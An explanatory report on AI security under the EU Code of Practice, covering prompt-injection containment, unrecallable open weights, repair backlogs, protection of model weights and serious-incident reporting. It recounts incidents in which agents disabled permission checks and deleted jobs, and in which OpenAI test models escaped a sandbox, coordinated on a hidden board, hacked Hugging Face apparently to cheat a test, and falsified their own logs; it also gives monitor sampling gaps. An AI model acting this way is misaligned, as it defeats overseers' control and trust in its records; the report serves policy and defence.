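Filters and training also reduce prompt injection, but they don't remove its underlying cause, and an attacker can send the same hidden text to many people at almost no cost. Even at the 0.21% attack success rate OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, hostile text that reached a million agents would hijack about 2,100 of them.

Limiting what a hijacked agent can do is more dependable. In the email example at the beginning, the attacker can steal the invoices only if the agent reads a stranger's message, opens the invoices and sends them to a new address. Software outside the model can block any of these steps, for example by keeping an agent that reads unsolicited mail out of the accounts folder, or by holding every message to a new recipient until the user approves it. Either restriction stops the theft even if the injection fools the model every time.

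Containment is also easier to check than a jailbreak fix. Engineers can assume the attacker fully controls the model, have the model attempt the forbidden action, and see whether the software blocks it. The result is usually a yes or no rather than a success rate that has to be estimated.

Restricting an agent makes it less convenient to use. An agent that asks before every action saves little time, and a user who gets fifty approval requests a day will start approving them unread. Harm can also come through actions the agent is still allowed to take, such as giving the user a false summary. Some agents need to read outside material, open private files and send messages to do their job at all. The developer can narrow each of these permissions but cannot remove any of them, so some risk remains in the products that customers find most useful.

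### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All of these fixes assume that the developer, or a company hosting the model, controls the computers that run it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can release a corrected version, and honest users may install it, but an attacker has no reason to. Patches for ordinary software work because the people running it are usually the ones at risk, whereas the person running a jailbroken model may be the attacker.

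An attacker who has a model's weights can run it without its filter, which is a separate program, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The attacker can also leave out any repair that adjusts the model's activity while it runs. This applies whether the weights were published or stolen.

In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that later safety work does not protect earlier models, and predicts that today's best models will be trivial to jailbreak by 2035, when biological knowledge will be as deadly as it is now. This is too pessimistic for hosted models, because a developer can put a new filter in front of an old model or retire it. But the argument holds for published weights, because their safeguards stay as they were on the day of release while attackers keep learning.

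The developer's useful decisions come before it publishes the model's weights. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, test how easily retraining strips out the safeguards, or hold the weights back and widen access gradually. After publication, it can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have.

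### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Even a fixable weakness has to wait if the people who could fix it are busy. AI tools may lengthen the wait by finding vulnerabilities faster than staff can repair them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this as a queue. In simplified form, the number of valid reports arriving each week is

Arrivals = θ × k × λ × U

where U is the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, λ is the share that people would find each week without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes discovery, and θ is the share of findings that need action. The backlog stays under control only if arrivals are below μ, the number of repairs that staff can complete in a week. The tipping point is therefore

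Critical k = μ ÷ (θ × λ × U)

Suppose a developer's systems contain 2,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities, people find 2% of them a week, and half the findings need action. That makes 20 valid reports a week, which a team with capacity for 30 can handle. The critical k, the speed-up in discovery above which a backlog grows, is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. If AI doubles the speed of discovery, 40 valid reports arrive each week, so the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. A new report would then wait about 17 weeks.

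This example assumes that U stays constant, with 80 new vulnerabilities appearing each week and people finding old ones at the same rate. If only 50 appeared each week, U would shrink until about 25 valid reports arrived each week, and the team could start to catch up. A surge of reports can therefore be temporary, but frequent product releases that steadily add new weaknesses keep the team's workload high.

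In the model, staff also become worse at ranking findings when they have more than they can assess, and they leave dangerous flaws waiting while they handle trivial ones. Meanwhile, attackers may use AI to turn a known flaw into a working attack sooner, so each week of delay increases the risk more.

Faghani also simulated an imaginary network of 260 computer systems in which AI made finding weaknesses eight times faster. The share of the network compromised, weighted by importance, was 0.657 when repair capacity was doubled, 0.828 when connections between systems were weakened by 60%, and 0.623 when both were done. Faghani writes in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks with a few heavily connected hubs, but this simulation used such a network and faster repair worked better. The results also do not show that containment works better than repair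 for AI agents.

The model describes a company maintaining many connected computers, and Faghani chose the inputs without data from a real organisation. It uses no measurements of any AI developer's backlog, so the figure of 520 illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. The model also treats each report as a separate job, but one filter update might resolve fifty jailbreak reports at once, or a variation might defeat the update the next day and lead to a new report. The narrower lesson is that paying for more discovery without paying for more repair can leave a developer with a longer list of known, unfixed weaknesses.

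### No deadline for a fix

Measure 5.1 of the EU's Code requires signatories to use safety mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and retraining attacks as examples of that pressure. Its examples of mitigations include filters, training the model to refuse, and gradual access. Signatories must take account of how they release the model, so a filter that might be enough for a hosted model would offer little protection if the weights were public.

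The measure gives no success rate at which a safeguard stops being sufficiently robust, and none of the Code's ten commitments sets a deadline for repairing one, even after a jailbreak has contributed to a death. The Code does set deadlines for other obligations. For example, a signatory normally has 10 days to report that its model was involved in a death.

Measure 4.2 partly fills the gap for the most serious weaknesses, because a signatory may not simply keep offering a model whose systemic risks are no longer acceptable. In principle, that is stricter than any deadline. But the signatory judges whether the risk is still acceptable, and if it decides that it is, it can take as long as it likes. The Commission can then step in with measures that include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

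A regulator could easily check whether a developer had met a fixed deadline, whereas experts can disagree for months about whether a filter is robust enough. A deadline would also push developers to hire enough repair staff and help people whose reports lead to no action. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported in December that a researcher who, working with people from CERT, had described ways round Anthropic's safeguards in July said that a jailbreak still worked and that the company was not answering emails. This is one person's allegation, but under the present rules a developer could do this without missing any repair deadline. A deadline would also limit how long a developer could keep a severe jailbreak secret on the grounds that it still works.

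Nobody has defined when a jailbreak is fixed. If a fix only has to stop the reported prompt, a developer can block that exact wording. Most developers would fail if they had to stop every variation, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. A single deadline for all reports would also make the queue worse. A team that receives 40 reports and can fix only 30 in time will miss a quarter of its deadlines, and it may choose the 30 that are easiest to fix.

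Rushing a fix can create new problems, as the extra false alarms after Fable 5's repair suggest. Anthropic had already rushed one set of safeguards at the model's launch, making them invisible to users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had hidden them to release the model quickly, because visible safeguards take time to make robust. It called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

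Most of these objections apply to a deadline for a lasting repair. They are much weaker against a deadline for containment, which would require a developer to confirm a severe report and act to limit the harm within a few days, even if that meant switching off a feature. Anthropic has already said that it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and that it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A regulator could combine a short deadline for containment with a dated plan for the full repair, and let the developer extend the plan if it gives reasons. Developers could not meet even the short deadline for models whose weights have been published, so the rule would have to apply to those models before release.

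## Protecting model weights and the systems around them

A developer cannot fix or recall a stolen copy of a model. Commitment 6 of the EU's Code therefore requires signatories to protect their models, and the physical infrastructure that holds them, from theft and from unauthorised access or release.

### Why stolen weights are a special loss

Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research, and the weights are the result. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen copy would cost far less, under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might work it out from the weights. By RAND's count, at least one leading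 model, and possibly a second, had permanently leaked by 2024.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal its model weights to grow as it closes off other ways to copy or misuse its models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is's account of the company's assessment.

Model weights are large and therefore slow to copy, which helps defenders. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the developer limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second. Copying the whole model would take about 11.6 days, during which someone might notice. The know-how behind a model doesn't have this protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

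### Choosing which attackers to defend against

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The signatory must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover at least two kinds of attacker, which the European Commission's text defines.

A "non-state external threat" is an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. The three Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI in 2026 were a smaller team, although breaking into a company falls far short of copying its weights.

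An "insider threat" comes from someone or something that already has access to sensitive resources. The definition includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. It also covers accidental leaks.

Signatories must add any "other expected threat actors", which could include foreign intelligence agencies. But they must then adopt measures good enough to stop each attacker they name, which gives them a reason to define the expected attackers narrowly.

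Anthropic's published standard for protecting weights, called ASL-3, may be narrower than the Code requires. It covers ordinary employees, but in May 2025 Anthropic changed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. The Code's definition of an insider makes no exception for skilled insiders, and one of its examples is a senior member of the research team. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a broader Security Goal than its public standard. If it has not, it would need to explain how excluding sophisticated insiders satisfies Measure 6.1.

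### What Appendix 4 asks for, and how to tell whether it works

Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a default measure. A written policy is weak evidence that a measure works, since staff may not follow it. Test results and records of failures are much better evidence.

Appendix 4.1 covers basic security across the company's network. It requires strong passwords with a second proof of identity, filtering of suspicious emails, rules on portable storage, and regular software updates. A signatory could show that updates work by listing every device and how long each serious flaw stayed open, since an average would hide a machine that nobody updated. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software more than two years after a fix became available. The software was on an employee's personal computer, which a list of company laptops would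 have missed.

Appendix 4.2 requires the signatory to protect unreleased weights wherever it stores, moves or runs them. The signatory must keep a secure register of every copy, raise an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and encrypt weights in storage and transit as appropriate. It must also restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for intruders and unauthorised devices. An auditor can test the register by scanning the signatory's machines for large unlisted files. This check is useful because researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Staff can test the alerts by copying a dummy file the size of the model to an unmanaged device and timing the response.

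Encryption is harder to maintain while a model is running, because the chips need to read the weights. Appendix 4.2 therefore calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". This keeps data in a protected part of the hardware, which can prove what code it is running before it receives the decryption key. RAND's experts strongly supported the technique in 2024 but considered it too immature for production. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still identifies gaps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. Evidence that confidential computing is switched on is therefore useful only with a statement of which attacks it can withstand.

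Appendix 4.3 covers the software and people that can access the weights in use. Signatories must approve each one individually and recheck the approvals at least every six months. A security team must review the software for weaknesses, or automated tools must do so to the company's highest standard for sensitive code. To test the reviewers, a developer could plant a known flaw in a test copy and see whether they find it. Signatories must also limit how many people can bypass the protected software, but the Code sets no number. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

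The same appendix suggests limiting how fast data can leave, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about that too. Suppose a service sends customers 100 million two-kilobyte answers a day, or 200 gigabytes. A limit of one megabyte per second would allow only 86 gigabytes a day, blocking more than half of the answers. Dividing the service between ten sites, each with its own limit, would solve this but leave ten copies of the weights to guard. A company that uses a model only internally can set a much tighter limit.

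### AI models as insiders

Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on people who might get access to unreleased weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. It also requires signatories to check training data for signs of tampering and to run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach.

A sandbox can fail through an ordinary configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how an error in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach real computer systems. The best evidence that a sandbox works is therefore a test in which a capable model or a human tester tries to get out. The developer should repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

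Another incident shows why records matter. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only because of the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nothing was monitoring the agents. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive computers.

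Monitoring may cover only a small share of AI traffic. Anthropic checks some of its internal AI traffic in full but only 0.2% of certain traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor picks exchanges at random, it has only about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of checking any of an agent's 100 harmful exchanges. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. This is among the few independent evidence sources on a developer's internal security, and it concerns monitoring models rather than storing weights.

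### Checking the defences

Appendix 4.5 covers assurance, meaning the checks that show whether the other measures meet the Security Goal. Signatories must:

- commission regular outside security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate;
- have red teams attack their networks and premises frequently;
- run a bug bounty for systems exposed to the public;
- test the integrity of staff periodically;
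- give outsiders a secure way to report security problems;
- install tools that detect intrusions on all networks and devices, with a security team to respond to alerts.

Several of these apply only "as appropriate". The condition on outside reviews is especially weak because a company with poor security may also misjudge its own expertise. The value of an outside review also depends on its scope, since a reviewer who examined the office network but had no access to the data centre can say little about the security of the weights. The most useful results of red-teaming are how far the attackers got and when the defenders noticed.

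An incident in April 2026 shows why developers need to measure detection time separately from response time. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key, which let them use models including the restricted Mythos Preview. They did not get any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks, which a record of response times alone would not show.

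Reporting channels are easy to test. A signatory can have someone unknown to the security team submit a realistic report, then measure how long it takes to reach an engineer who can act on it.

### Replacing a listed measure

Measure 6.2 lets signatories replace any of the default measures in Appendix 4 with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the substitute in the Model Report. For example, a company could disable the USB ports on its computers instead of writing a policy on portable storage. That would probably work better, and an inspector could check it by plugging in a device.

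The flexibility is sensible, because companies' systems differ and security methods change quickly. But many objectives require only a "reduction" of some risk, without stating how much. A substitute that reduces the risk slightly, and much less than the default measure would, could still arguably meet the objective. The Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of systemic risk should count against such a substitute, and so should the requirement that the measures together meet the Security Goal. A fair comparison would test the default measure and the substitute against the same attacks and report the results.

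Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so that a small early version doesn't need the same protection as a finished model. However, the developer has to predict the model's capabilities well enough to have the stronger measures ready in time, since a thief could steal the weights before the model is fully tested.

### Which models are exempt

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption covers only this commitment, so the signatory must still assess the model's risks and maintain its safety mitigations.

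The Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths, such as when one is better at biology and the other at hacking. The safest reading is that the downloadable model must be at least as good in every dangerous capability. According to rud.is, the freely available GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even if this is right, Mythos 5 would not be exempt, because an exempt model must be inferior to the downloadable one. The exemption could still remove protection from a strong model soon after a better one becomes available to download.

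The duty also ends once a model's weights are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them. Withdrawing a model from sale is not enough, because a stored copy can still be stolen. Secure deletion has to include backups, which the register of copies should help the signatory find. The Code does not say who must make the weights available, so the duty would apparently also end if a thief posted them online. Guarding the original would then have little point, though the signatory would still have to deal with the harm.

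### RAND's security levels

The Code mentions RAND's 2024 study as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their security with, but it does not require them to meet any particular security level. RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

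| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Restricted software for reaching weights, two independent layers of security |
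| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight layers |

The attackers that every Security Goal must cover closely resemble those in SL3, but the measures in Appendix 4 come from several levels, and a company could carry out many of them without reaching SL3 as a whole. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. RAND presents its lists of measures as a rough guide, not a certification standard.

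### What developers say about their own security

Most developers publish goals for weight security without saying what level they have reached. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 company policies, and all address weight security except the one from Naver, a South Korean company.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels most directly. Its September 2025 framework recommends SL2 for models that pass its first thresholds for helping with weapons or hacking, and SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends SL4, but only if the whole field adopts it. These recommendations do not show what security Google has achieved. The Future of Life Institute, which compared eight developers in November 2025, found that the framework specifies no concrete measures for the levels. Google says this is because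 it expects the measures to change substantially.

OpenAI lists security practices for its more dangerous models, including access management and several layers of defence, instead of committing to a RAND security level. For its highest-risk models, Meta promises to prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so cost can limit the protection. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

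Anthropic says in its August 2026 report that its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no leading developer can currently stop such states. Anthropic lists ten controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and hourly identity checks for its most powerful cloud accounts. It blacked out caveats to six of the controls without revealing which six, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the controls are.

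### Could any company stop a well-resourced state?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts' views on the higher levels ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, is more hopeful. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. That is 100 times the people and about 1,000 times the money in the Code's definition of a non-state threat.

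Thiergart and colleagues' design puts the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only approved code, and staff must carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. These restrictions might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The design is for developing models and using them internally, so a company that also sold access to the model online would presumably need a less isolated copy. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data.

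Public evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a company that knows of no theft cannot conclude that none has happened. Anthropic has little to gain from admitting its limits, so its admission is more persuasive than a claim of strong security would be. For now, the sceptics are probably right about SL5.

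SL4 would still be worthwhile because a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a company's weights. RAND estimates that leading state agencies can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but can give only a handful top priority. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not produce the strongest protection. One likely reason is that a company whose weights are stolen loses its investment, while other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

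A signatory that cannot stop a state from stealing its model still has to meet the Code's overall test that the risk from theft is acceptable. It could argue that a capable state would gain little from the model, perhaps because the state could already carry out the attacks the model would help with or train a similar model itself. That argument is plausible for a model that helps with known weapons, but much weaker for one that can automate AI research, because even a rich state might gain years of progress by stealing it.

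## Reporting a serious incident to regulators

Commitment 9 of the EU's Code requires signatories to file a report only when a model is involved in serious harm, not for every weakness they find. The deadlines range from two to 15 days. It can be hard to tell when a deadline starts, or whether the duty applies at all, as when OpenAI models broke into another company's computers during an internal test in July 2026.

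### Serious incidents and near misses

The AI Act lists four kinds of harm that make an incident serious, whether the AI causes them directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

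The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that makes a model give usable instructions for making a nerve agent. If nobody has acted on the instructions, this is at most a near miss, and the signatory can fix the vulnerability without filing an incident report. If someone has used them to kill, the signatory must report the incident within 10 days of learning that its model was involved.

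The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as break-ins and thefts of data, but the Act's list of four harms does not mention them. Since the Act's definitions override the Code's glossary where the two conflict, a signatory could argue that a breach counts only if it also leads to one of those harms. That reading would leave the cybersecurity deadline with little purpose, because the Code applies it to breaches such as the theft of model weights, which may hurt nobody until the thief uses them. A cautious signatory would report a breach even if it had not yet led to any of the four harms.

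Signatories to the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks. If a near miss is a sign that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, a signatory may have to reassess its whole framework. But signatories have to include near misses in an incident report only if the near misses form a pattern connected to a serious incident.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more widely, to include events that could have caused harm. Reports of such events would give regulators earlier warning, because a near miss often has the same cause as a later disaster. Regulators would also receive far more reports, since almost any severe jailbreak could have led to harm.

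A reasonable compromise would be to require reports of near misses in which a model got past a security control. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the non-profit that tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. A regulator could handle that many reports. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

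### What to report, and by when

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report, which goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
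| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. The signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere. Signatories can miss a deadline in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

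Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The initial report must contain the first seven:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
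8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got round;
9. any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

If a signatory does not yet know something on the list, it must say so in the report. While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. According to the European Commission's text, an incident is resolved once the signatory has remedied the harm, if possible, and has assessed and mitigated the related systemic risks.

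The Code sets no deadline for repairs, so a signatory could delay its final report by leaving the incident unresolved, although it would still have to submit updates every four weeks.

Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. They also have to collect information before an incident happens, because logs may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of it. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that the principle is untested for AI.

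### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find ways to cheat on the test. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
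| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory, a software store inside its research network, and takes it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
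| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts wider containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the internal models concerned |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

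JFrog received reports of more than one flaw. The 6 July report was about a weakness that agents had used to gain administrator control. OpenAI fixed it, but the agents then found another way out through the same software. In its public disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had also told JFrog about the previously unknown flaw behind the escape. The exact date of that second report is unclear.

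Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag the intrusion. The company fixed the flaws in its data-processing software, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company published a more detailed timeline on 27 July, in which it counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

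Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. Wrongly blocked requests can therefore slow the response to an incident as well as annoy ordinary users.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI found out that its own models were responsible nine days after the break-in began.

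### When did the five days start?

On the plainest reading, OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by Saturday 25 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly well within that period, but a blog post is not a report to the AI Office. The post omitted, for example, the start and end dates of the break-in, which are the first item on the Code's list.

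*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office. Neither OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July nor its August summary mentions this notice. Without the date of the notice, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

One could also argue that the reporting period started earlier. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. If this was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. With that report, the AI Office could at least have asked why the tests had resumed.

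The events of 5 July were probably a near miss. The damage was an outage inside OpenAI's research network, and the company restored the service within about a day. A regulator would want to know about a near miss like this, but the Code did not require OpenAI to report it separately.

It is also unclear when a company "becomes aware" of something. One OpenAI team saw the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. The Code does not specify whether one team's knowledge counts as the signatory's. If it does not count, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report. Similarly, when an outside firm runs the tests, the developer's reporting period may not start until that firm tells the developer what happened.

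If OpenAI filed its initial report on 25 July, its first update was due by 22 August, four days before it published the technical report. On 26 August, OpenAI was still upgrading its research systems, so the incident was arguably unresolved. If OpenAI had considered the incident resolved that day, the final report would have been due by 25 October.

None of this could have led to a fine in July 2026. The duties for new models had applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. A report still missing after those powers began could have led to a fine.

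### What OpenAI repaired

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and blocked the hacking test from running anywhere in the company. It cut off the research environment's outgoing connections and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

By 23 July, staff reported having shut down all work with the family of internal models involved and locked away the weights. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and the models derived from it. It found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A complete register of copies, which the Code requires for unreleased weights, should make it easier to find versions that are still running on the first day.

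OpenAI's longer-term fixes address the warnings that staff missed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test had continued while staff investigated. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

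OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar kind of incident.

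Another OpenAI experiment suggests an easier precaution, which is to leave safeguards on during testing. Rerunning the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Developers remove safeguards in such tests to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. They may have to accept a less exact measurement or build much stronger isolation around the test.

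The repairs also delayed OpenAI's research. The company paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

### How far outsiders could check the account

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 full transcripts, which include the models' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

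This is strong independent evidence of what the agents did, but it does not confirm OpenAI's account of its response, because the company's investigation and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but most of what the public knows about the repairs comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

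The investigators also found that the agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, though it was small in each case. But items 5 and 8 on the Code's list depend on such records, so a developer needs at least one set of logs that the model cannot reach. When OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, it also preserved the service's storage, which is evidence that staff can easily destroy when they are hurrying to restore a service.

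### Models that never reach the market

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable may depend on which models take part. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

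The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it has no duty to report incidents involving an unreleased model, however serious they are.

That argument is hard to make for GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards, but the Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. GPT-5.6 agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data to a public page, so they took a real part in the break-in. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had placed the model on the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which versions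 were available there.

If OpenAI had tested only the research model, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm, but the duty to report might not have applied. That would be a strange result, because a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable and, during testing, its least restricted.

There are three arguments for covering such models anyway. The first is that the exclusion applies "before" a model is placed on the market, which suggests a temporary stage on the way to release. A company that uses a model internally for months, with no plan to sell it, is arguably no longer prototyping. However, OpenAI used the model only for research, which the exclusion protects.

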